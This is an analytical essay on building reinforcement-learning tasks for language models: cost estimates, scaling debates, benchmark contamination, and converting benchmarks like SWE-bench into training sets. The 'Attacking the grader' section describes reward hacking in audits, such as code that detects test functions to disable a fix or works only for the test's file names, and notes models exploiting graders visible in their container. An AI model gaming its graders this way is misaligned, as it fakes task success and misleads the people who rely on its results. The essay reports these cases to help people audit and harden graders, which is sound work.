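Erdil and colleagues argue that labs should spend far more on each task. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering tasks to labs, and their article ends with a hiring notice. Their reasoning is that cheap tasks waste the expensive computing power that a lab uses to train on them. In August 2025 they estimated what that computing power would soon cost:

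| Use | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 500,000 tokens at $15 per million | $7.50 |
| One training run | 64 attempts at $7.50 | $480 |
| Five training runs | 5 × $480 | $2,400 |

The $15 per million tokens is the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output. Erdil and colleagues treat this as the real cost because a lab could have sold the same computing power to customers. Their figure for the length of an attempt is a forecast, which assumes a fivefold increase within a year from a typical length at that time of about 100,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the cost is $96 per run and $480 over five runs.

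They chose 64 attempts "as in the DeepSeek-R1 training run", but DeepSeek-AI used 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero. With 16, the estimate falls to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. But the calculation also assumes that the model sees each task only once per run. NVIDIA's 1.5B model went through its tasks at least 11 times, and that much repetition would make the computing cost much higher.

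Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives a much lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He guesses that a long attempt costs between $0.10 and $1 and that a lab might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at each task, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize's five runs involve 320 attempts, well within his range, so the disagreement is about the cost of one attempt, which Mechanize puts at $7.50.

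Greenblatt thinks it could be reasonable to spend about as much on a task as on the computing power to train on it, at least to within a factor of ten. By his estimate, labs that pay $200 to $2,000 per task already do this, but by Mechanize's estimate, many of them spend too little. Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 figure to suggest that cheap tasks may waste computing power, so that part of their case rests on a vendor's estimate.

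The two sums don't have to be equal in any case. Erdil and colleagues are right that data and computing power complement each other, so more of one makes the other more useful, but that doesn't determine the best ratio between them. If a $300 task is as informative as a $3,000 one, a lab should buy the cheaper one however much it spends on chips. How much a lab should pay per task depends on how much paying more improves the model's performance, and Greenblatt says the returns to quality are unclear.

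Erdil and colleagues also predicted that within about a year, labs would spend a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models. Five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported $200 to $2,000 per task. In November 2026, after the year was up, the highest ordinary price for a record in Huxiu's report was about $1,500. Prices in China may be lower than in the US, and a record isn't quite the same product as a finished task with a grader. The forecast therefore looks somewhat too high for typical tasks, though it may be right for the most complex ones.

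Competition may be one reason. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and probably wants many vendors in the market so that prices fall. Erdil and colleagues also expected labs to move away from tasks that programs generate cheaply, but researchers have kept developing ways to generate them, as Apple's 458,752 tool-use tasks show.

### Whether computing power is the tighter limit

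In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) will soon become too expensive to scale up, whatever tasks are available. He compares using more computing power to train a model for longer with RL against using it to let a finished model write more before answering, which researchers call inference scaling.

Ord's main evidence is two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. The model's score on the AIME maths exam rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computing power for inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much for RL. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds a roughly constant amount to the score, and that amount is about half as large for RL. Matching the gain from inference therefore takes about four tenfold increases in RL computing power instead of two, or 10,000 times as much instead of 100.

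The figure of 10,000 is rounded. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in computing power is 16.5 points per increase, so a gain of 60 points would take about 3.6 increases, or roughly 4,300 times as much. Ord also uses a chart for o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. At that rate, the same gain would take about 7,400 times as much. Neither number changes his conclusion much, since even 4,300 times is a huge increase.

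Developers could afford such increases at first because RL used very little computing power. If RL uses 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord points to a chart from xAI suggesting that Grok 4 reached parity in July 2025. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps from RL, then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

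If Ord is right, more tasks alone wouldn't help a lab for long, because it couldn't afford enough attempts at them. But his charts don't show why RL scales so poorly. A curve can flatten because RL extracts little information from each attempt, as he argues, or because the model is running out of tasks it can learn from. OpenAI published neither the tasks nor their pass rates, so outsiders can't distinguish between the two explanations.

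Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data is too thin for strong conclusions. The charts have few points and don't show how OpenAI trained the models, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI also points to a study in which a better training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though the study used much less computing power than o1 did.

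Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the slope would cut the increase in computing power needed for Ord's 60-point gain from 10,000 times to 100 times. Epoch AI infers, but hasn't measured, that RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o3, largely because of better and more varied tasks. If so, the quality of tasks helps determine how much a lab gets from its computing power, and Ord's estimate partly reflects how poor the early tasks were.

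Epoch AI also disputes that expensive inference is a lasting problem, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, another reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Cheaper tokens also make RL cheaper, since the model spends much of its training writing attempts.

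Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. They credit both a large increase in RL computing power and the large volume of data that OpenAI bought. Because computing power and data grew together, we can't tell from the models' improvement which one was the limiting input.

### Whether better tasks would speed up progress

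Some people argued in 2025 that labs had been training on poor environments and that progress would jump once they had good ones. Greenblatt disagreed because labs had been improving their environments all along. He expected that these improvements had produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further ones would continue the existing trend rather than push progress above it. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it.

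Greenblatt adds that if labs suddenly put much more effort into environments, they would take it from other work that was nearly as useful. This is a good argument against expecting a sudden jump, but tasks could still be a bottleneck, because the trend itself may depend on a constant supply of better ones. Greenblatt expected better tasks to matter a lot, though probably less than some other factor.

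Progress has been rapid since then. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt extrapolated that models would reach a month of work on easily checked tasks in about three years, or in 2028. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

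This growth rate is fairly robust, but the horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

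Rapid growth in time horizons is strong evidence that developers haven't run out of useful training material for software. It is much weaker evidence on whether more or better tasks would have sped up progress further. Even if progress did speed up, that wouldn't prove the people Greenblatt was arguing against right, because the speed-up could have other causes.

One possible cause is that AI now helps with the research. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using confidential information from Anthropic. Its central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had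 no decisive evidence for that explanation.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This counts against the idea that a shortage of tasks is about to halt progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how tasks figured in METR's judgment. AI could also be relieving a shortage of tasks by helping people build them, in which case tasks would have been a bottleneck until recently.

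The clearest sign that rewards still limit progress is that progress differs between subjects. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, where software can easily check answers. It cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Developers have also focused on programming and maths for commercial and scientific reasons, so ease of checking isn't the only possible explanation.

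METR's November tests found a similar gap, with models weaker at tasks that needed judgment than at coding, Newsroom America reports. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Designing an evaluation is much like designing a training task, because both need a problem of the right difficulty and a reliable way to score it. METR wanted original research evaluations, which are harder to produce than bug-fixing tasks, so models may already be good at making routine tasks. But for the most demanding tasks, models haven't yet replaced the people who know what to test and how to grade it.

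## How a benchmark can be turned into training tasks

Benchmarks are an obvious source of training tasks because their builders have already done much of the expert work that is hard to scale. Like a training task, a benchmark item has a prompt and a grader, and someone has usually checked that the two match. Barber and Denain report that labs use the same kinds of environment for training and benchmarking, although an employee of one startup put demand for training at 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. One researcher told them that the best task builders are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

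SWE-bench, the best-known case, was built to measure models. Each of its tasks consists of a repository, an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) and the tests that came with the programmers' own fix. Other researchers have since used this format to build much larger training sets.

### What a benchmark lacks

To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. That is very few tasks for training, but it is plenty for measurement, because the standard error of a model's score is only about 2.2 percentage points when it solves about half of them.

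A good benchmark item also isn't necessarily a good training task. If one model always solves an item and another never does, the item separates the two models perfectly but teaches neither of them, because each model's attempts all get the same grade.

Benchmark builders also tend to test their graders less rigorously than training does. The standard check for a SWE-bench task is that the tests fail on the original code and pass with the programmers' fix. This shows that a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix earns it or that only correct fixes do. In a benchmark run, a faulty test only distorts the score, but in training, the updates reinforce whatever passes, including incorrect fixes.

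### How far 500 items go

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic figure for the share of tasks that are effective. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempted each of 1,087 SWE-bench-style tasks eight times, all of which had passed an audit. It never solved 138 of the tasks, always solved 379 and sometimes solved 570, or 52%.

Suppose a developer sets aside 100 of a benchmark's 500 items for testing, and 52% of the remaining 400 are effective. That leaves about 210 tasks. At R1-Zero's rate of 32 questions per step, they would last between six and seven steps. Tan and colleagues found little harm in using a problem up to 25 times. With that much reuse, the 210 tasks would last about 160 steps, or 1.6% of R1-Zero's 10,400. At the same rates of effectiveness and reuse, a set of 100,000 tasks would contain 52,000 effective ones, enough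 for about 41,000 steps.

These numbers are rough, and the effective share depends on the model. At 25%, the share NVIDIA found for its stalled 1.5B model, the benchmark would supply only 100 tasks.

A set of this size can still be useful for a short run, though a long run would need many more tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained their 9B model on 512 audited tasks for 80 steps, and its average score on two other benchmarks rose by 3.9 points.

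### Setting items aside

A developer who wants to train on a benchmark must first set aside some items for testing. Splitting the items at random is risky because those from the same repository share code and conventions, so a model could do well on the test items just by having learned that repository. *ThunderSync* (2026), a method for speeding up agent training, therefore splits a large set of software tasks by repository, with 124 repositories for training and seven for development. In a set of terminal tasks, it keeps every variant in the same split as its original.

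Some benchmarks come with an official training split. *EMMA* (2026), a study of agents with memory, used the 90 training tasks that AppWorld provides. KramaBench has 104 tasks and no official split, so *EMMA* assigned 28 of them to training.

Holding items back helps only if the model hasn't already seen them. SWE-bench's issues and fixes come from public repositories, which many AI developers use for pretraining. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one Django issue from a short hint. Such items are also poor training tasks, because a model that remembers the fix earns the reward without diagnosing the bug.

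A builder can protect tasks from contamination by not publishing them. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) released three tasks and held back the other 18 as uncontaminated tests, which leaves the public only three to train on. Each copy of a task also contains a canary, a unique string that developers can use to find the task in training text and remove it.

### Solving tasks blind

In a blind solve, an expert attempts a task with only the information the model will have. If the expert's solution is right but fails the tests, the grader is too strict or the prompt leaves something out. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible unless another person has solved it blind.

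Automatic checks usually can't establish that a grader is reliable. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires each grader to return 0 at the starting state and 1 at a reference state where the work is complete. A grader could meet this rule and still reject every correct solution except the reference. The project therefore stress-tests and repairs its graders in a separate stage.

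OpenAI found many graders of this kind in SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
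- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A programmer who chose any other name would fail. In another task, the issue describes one bug in a maths function, but the tests also cover two others that the programmers fixed at the same time.

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult problems to review, so the 59.4% flaw rate isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems it found mean that at least 16.4% of all 500 are flawed. Because of these flaws and the contamination, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

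In July OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Investigator agents working with a researcher flagged 27.4%, while a review by five engineers per task flagged 34.1%. The main faults were overly strict tests, prompts with missing requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable as stated.

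The best score on those 731 tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that fails only 19.7% of tasks must be passing some of the 27.4% or more that reviewers called broken. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests cover too little. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail, and it would be bad for training to reinforce either habit.

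OpenAI attributes much of the problem to the origin of the tests. Programmers write a test to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, not to define every acceptable solution. The same is true of tests in training sets built on the same template. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs in SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks from real repositories.

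For each suspicious-looking requirement in the tests, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol write alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the programmers' fix in that detail. They counted a task as flawed if its tests rejected an alternative that the model that wrote it judged reasonable. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had tests that reject correct fixes. When two of the researchers checked 45 suspicious requirements without seeing the verdicts, they both agreed on 33, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

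Zhang and colleagues tried to repair tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. They kept the result only if it passed a new audit and didn't reveal the solution, which happened in 184 of 588 attempts. In one case, adding one sentence raised the 9B model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

### Attacking the grader

Blind solves mostly reveal graders that are too strict. To find lenient ones, a builder has to try to earn the reward without doing the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models do this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models saw the issue, the tests and part of the real fix, and wrote code changes meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. One successful change checked whether either of two test functions was calling the code and, if so, disabled the fix. Another worked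 only for the file names that appeared in the test.

The 28.5% success rate that Gupta and Joshi quote comes from the first version of this audit, and Rajan has since lowered it to 22.4%. On three of the 14 tasks behind the original figure, the supposedly wrong change was just the real fix. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks where a wrong change passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
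| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the real fix | 32.0% |

A model in training doesn't have access to the real fix, so the last figure is the most relevant of the three. "Wrong" means that the change behaved differently from the real fix on at least one input, so some changes counted as wrong could be valid alternatives. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories. Even so, a grader that held up against last year's model could easily fail against a newer one.

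Ordinary attempts exploit such gaps less often than an attacker can. Rajan checked 873 successful attempts that researchers had used to train an open coding model, and a language model judged that 6.9% were wrong fixes. In a newer public set, the rate was 2.3%. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate on SWE-bench Verified. After strengthening the tests, they found that about one in five solutions from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests was wrong. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so there is no single rate for a SWE-bench-style grader.

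Stronger tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the reference fix. Rajan also had trouble with automatic repairs by a language model. According to its output, the loopholes in seven tasks were closed, but running the new tests confirmed this for only one. A later pipeline, which kept a test only if the real fix passed and the wrong one failed, produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

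Expert repair is slow and doesn't catch every flaw. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Afterwards, one-shot attacks by Claude Sonnet 5.5 still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Lenient grading isn't inevitable in a benchmark, though. On a set of scientific tasks, an agent failed to cheat on any of the 61 it finished. The graders for those tasks check outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps rather than code changes.

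It is less clear how much lenient tests harm a model trained on them. When Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes, the trained model's scores on other benchmarks didn't change detectably. But those benchmarks also accept some wrong fixes, so the model could have improved without its scores showing it.

### Filtering by pass rate

Once the graders are sound, a developer can run the current model several times on each task and keep the tasks it sometimes solves. The graders need to be fixed first because many tasks that look too hard are actually broken. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of SWE-Gym, 74% of the tasks the model never solved had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

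This might suggest that a pass-rate filter would remove most of the errors without an audit. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the 9B model on several sets of 512 tasks, three times each. These are the average percentages of tasks solved on the parts of two benchmarks that they kept for testing:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
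| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original ones, while the filter gave no overall gain. Scores varied by a few points between runs and some overlapped, but every run on audited tasks had a higher average across the two benchmarks than any run on the original tasks. The two sets were the same size and had nearly the same average difficulty, so neither size nor average difficulty explains the gain.

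The filter failed because it removed tasks that hardly affected the model. Broken tasks that the model never solved produced 11.1% of the groups of attempts, but only 0.9% of the groups with mixed grades. The filter kept all the broken tasks that the model sometimes solved, which produced 19.5% of the mixed groups.

One such task is to add a warning that a certain kind of input will soon stop working, with no wording specified. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two happened to use the programmers' exact sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording was different. The update therefore taught the model to reproduce that sentence.

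This is strong evidence for auditing before filtering, though it comes from one small model and one training set. A filter still saves computing power. In *ProgAgent*, independent agents first checked 250 candidate tasks by writing and running their own solutions, and the pass-rate filter then removed only 35.

A developer who filters a benchmark's questions should filter only the ones used for training, because filtering the test questions would change what the benchmark measures. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) turned three benchmarks of puzzles and planning problems into training data for a model that writes prompts. It dropped training questions whose outcome didn't depend on the prompt, which removed up to half of the training data in some cases, but it left the validation and test questions unfiltered.

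A label such as "medium difficulty" is of little use on its own, because difficulty depends on the model. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who publishes pass rates also state the model, the number of attempts, the grader and the date.

### Producing variants

After all this, a 500-item benchmark might have only one or two hundred usable tasks left, so a developer needs a way to make more. Singhal and colleagues could run the official question generators for two of their benchmarks. SWE-bench has no such generator because its tasks come from the history of real projects.

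Language models can write variants instead. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) began with 639 checked tasks and repeatedly built new tasks from earlier ones, validating each before accepting it. The first round produced 2,820 tasks, and fifteen rounds produced 37,484, or about 59 for every original. At the same rate, a benchmark's 400 training items would yield about 23,500 tasks, of which about 12,000 would be useful at an effective share of 52%.

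That estimate is optimistic, because variants of the same few hundred tasks are unlikely to be as varied as independent tasks. The variants can also be too similar to the test items, so the project compared samples of its tasks with 235 items from three benchmarks.

*SETA* (2026), which also generates terminal tasks, can make a task harder, make it easier or move it to a new context, depending on how well the model in training performs on the original. Training works better when difficulty changes along with the model, whereas benchmark builders usually want difficulty to stay fixed so that scores remain comparable.

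### From SWE-bench to 365,000 tasks

The larger software sets keep SWE-bench's form but automate different parts of the work. These are some of them, with sizes from Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* and the datasets' own papers:

| Training set | Tasks | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Real issues and fixes |
| R2E-Gym (selected part) | 4,578 | Real code changes with generated issues |
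| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | Real code changes in 20 languages |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | About 12,800 repositories |
| SWE-smith | 88,130 | Bugs inserted into working code |

SWE-smith avoids the search for suitable old bugs by breaking working code and keeping the tests that catch the damage. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes an earlier version of SWE-smith with 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, or about 390 per repository. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to work out how to install and test each project, and drew its 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories, or about nine per repository. *daVinci-Env* (2026) introduced OpenSWE, which averages between three and four tasks per repository.

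The sets with more repositories may be more valuable than their size suggests, since extra variety helped more than extra tasks in Apple's results on tool use. Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 further tasks, with problem statements generated from the programmers' descriptions of their changes.

Prime Intellect, which sells computing infrastructure for training, combined many of these sets in a July 2026 release of 23 collections. The release contains roughly 365,000 tasks, made up of about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 terminal tasks and 137,600 search tasks. Most of the tasks already existed. The company gave them a common interface, stored about 135,000 ready-made software images, and checked some of the collections.

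For each software task it checked, Prime Intellect confirmed that the tests failed when nobody changed the code and passed with the reference fix, retrying failures up to ten times. It published the results for five training collections:

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 |
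| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 |

Across all five collections, the company kept 34,554 of 65,973 tasks, or 52%. Most of the dropped tasks came from SWE-rebench V2, partly because the company dropped whole languages whose images were broken. It kept 83% of the tasks in the other four collections. The headline total of 365,000 still counts all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, so it is higher than the number that passed the company's own checks. The total also includes well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which most developers would want to keep for testing.

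Prime Intellect acknowledges that running the reference fix can't reveal tests that reject other correct fixes, and it considers such tests a source of noise in training. It has also seen models exploit the grading in its own runs, since the agent works in the same container as the grader. Two of the original collections had left tests or grading scripts where an agent could read them. Prime Intellect now hides these files until the attempt is over and plans to move grading to a separate container.

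The release makes a shortage of raw software tasks look unlikely, at least for open developers, but tasks with reliable rewards may still be scarce. If the other collections have a rate of overly strict tests close to SWE-Gym's 55%, a developer would have to discard or repair a large share of the tasks.

### Maths sets built to train or to measure

*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much filtering it can take to turn existing maths problems into a training set. The team started with 2.869 million questions, largely from an online maths forum where people ask and answer in ordinary prose. They removed questions that resembled benchmark items, kept those that GPT-4o rated as difficult, and required several solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to agree on an answer that a program could check. This left about 95,000 questions, or one in 30, and the team added 8,000 easier ones from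 another set.

The work on DeepMath cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and used 127,000 GPU hours, or about $1.45 and 1.3 GPU hours for each of the 95,000 problems. Even at $2 per GPU hour, the total would be only about $4 per problem, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that labs pay for a typical commissioned task. The comparison favours DeepMath because people had already written the questions for free and maths needs almost no environment, but it shows that large-scale filtering can be cheap when the raw material exists.

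He and colleagues had used only sources meant for training, yet they found matches for 90% of the problems in the 2024 AIME and 76.6% of those in MATH500. These rates probably overstate direct copying. One of their examples pairs a question about the number of routes through a 20-by-20 grid with an AIME problem about paths on an 8-by-8 grid that change direction exactly four times. The questions are related, but knowing the answer to one wouldn't reveal the answer to the other. For a training set, it is reasonable to remove too many such questions rather than too few.

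Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-BEYOND*, wanted problems that small open models can't solve, to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable. They ruled out DeepMath-103K as a source because its builders had designed it to be solvable. Starting from 53,682 other problems, they removed those with answers that are awkward to grade and those that a 7B model solved within 16 attempts. They then took a random sample of the rest and kept a problem only if at least one of two stronger models reproduced its listed answer. This check guards against the mistake that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, where a pass rate of zero usually meant the grader was faulty.

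Finally, they gave each of their small models 1,024 attempts at every problem. On 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt, and on 41, all the base models did. The experiments took more than 20,000 GPU hours, or over 110 for each of the 181 problems, because showing that a model can't solve a problem takes far more attempts than showing that it can.

The problems in MATH-Beyond would be nearly useless for training the models that failed them. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row probably has a pass rate below about 0.3%. At that rate, fewer than 5% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. MATH-Beyond is still informative as a test, because any problem a model solves after training is one it practically couldn't solve before. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that several models trained with reinforcement learning still did poorly on it.

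The newer Qwen3 models did better, so some of the same problems could supply useful rewards for training them. Whether a set of problems is useful for training or only for evaluation therefore depends partly on the model.

### Benchmarks released for training

Some recent benchmarks are meant for training from the start. Zapier, which connects business apps, built AutomationBench to test agents on office workflows. *Own Your Intelligence*, a Prime Intellect product page, advertises AutomationBench's 600 tasks as ready for a training run with a single command. This removes the engineering work of converting the benchmark, but the benchmark is still small. Setting aside 100 tasks for testing would leave about 260 effective ones, by the same arithmetic as for the 500-item benchmark.

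*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) turned Vericoding, a benchmark in which models write programs that a computer can prove correct, into training tasks. It used a language model to remove tasks whose formal specification was unfaithful or trivial, or gave away the solution, which left 1,149 to divide between training and testing. Training on a harder subset reduced overfitting, but the model's improvement on new tasks didn't last. A nearly perfect grader is therefore not enough if the set of tasks is small or too difficult.

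The split between training and test tasks is clearest in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which released an environment for finding faults in AI training jobs. The environment has 1,200 tasks for training, 200 hard ones, 236 for testing and 241 with unfamiliar wording and types of fault. A program recalculates the right answers and gives partial credit, and the tasks are meant to be neither trivial nor impossible for the models in the study. The researchers didn't use the 241 unfamiliar tasks until the final experiment, so the training tasks can supply rewards while the unused ones still measure progress. A program also generates the tasks, so a developer who runs out can make more, though they would all concern one narrow type of work.

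## What a benchmark can still measure after training on it

If a benchmark's 500 problems are a fair sample of competition maths, a model's score on them is an estimate of how it would do on the rest. Training on those problems makes that estimate unreliable, because the model can then get them right without being able to solve others like them. In the one-example experiments, the model learned to solve its training problem nearly every time, but its score on MATH500 was 73.6%.

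Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the test items and can solve a share *a* of the others. Its score is

$$m + (1-m)a$$

which is *m*(1 − *a*) too high. If two models can really solve 40% and 60% of such problems and both have memorised half the test, they score 70% and 80%. Memorisation therefore helps the weaker model more and makes the two look closer than they are.

### Test items, held-out items and lookalikes

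The most direct way to train for a benchmark is to train on the test items. A high score afterwards shows only that the model has learned those items. A low score is still informative, because the model failed on questions it was trained on.

How much a benchmark score rises depends on how the model trains on the questions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks to a model's training data. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to these questions raised its average score by 8.8 points more than training on clean data did. When the model only attempted the questions and received rewards, a short run brought no significant gain over RL on clean questions. This fits Ord's point about information, since a worked solution contains the whole answer and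 a grade carries at most one bit. Longer RL on the same questions can still teach the model to answer them, as it did in the one-example runs. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that RL after training on the worked solutions made the contamination harder to detect.

A model can raise its score on a benchmark by training on the test questions without their answers. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues used the model's own most common answer to each test question as the answer key. After 30 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 had risen from 40.8% to 62.1%. On SynLogic's puzzles, where its most common answer was almost always wrong, the score rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Some of the MATH500 gain may be real skill, but retesting on the same 500 questions can't show how much.

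A developer can instead train on some of a benchmark's items and test on the rest. The score is then a fair estimate of performance on tasks from that source, but not necessarily on others. A model that does well on held-out SWE-bench tasks can fix bugs in well-known Python projects, but may do worse on a company's private code in another language. Small test splits also give imprecise scores. With 100 test items and a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, more than the 3.9 points that Zhang and colleagues' 9B model gained from training. Testing the model on the same items before and after training reduces the error somewhat, but a developer with 500 items still has to choose between more training data and a more precise score.

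Finally, a developer can build new tasks that resemble the benchmark. If none of them is a close copy of a test item, the score still accurately measures ability on that type of task, but it is weaker evidence of wider ability. A high SWE-bench score from a model that was not trained on such tasks suggests general programming skill. If the model was trained on tens of thousands of similar bug reports, the same score mostly shows that it is good at fixing reported bugs. That skill is useful, but it gives less reason to expect the model to design a new system well.

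### Memorised questions in Qwen2.5

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has seen a test, because developers seldom publish their pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Mirage or Method*, found a way to check from the model's output. They gave each model the first part of a benchmark question, let it continue by always choosing the most probable next word, and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly.

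One MATH-500 problem asks for how many whole numbers *n* above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. From the first 40% of the text, which stops before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the missing words and then the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors. This is the percentage of questions that two models completed exactly from the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
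|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

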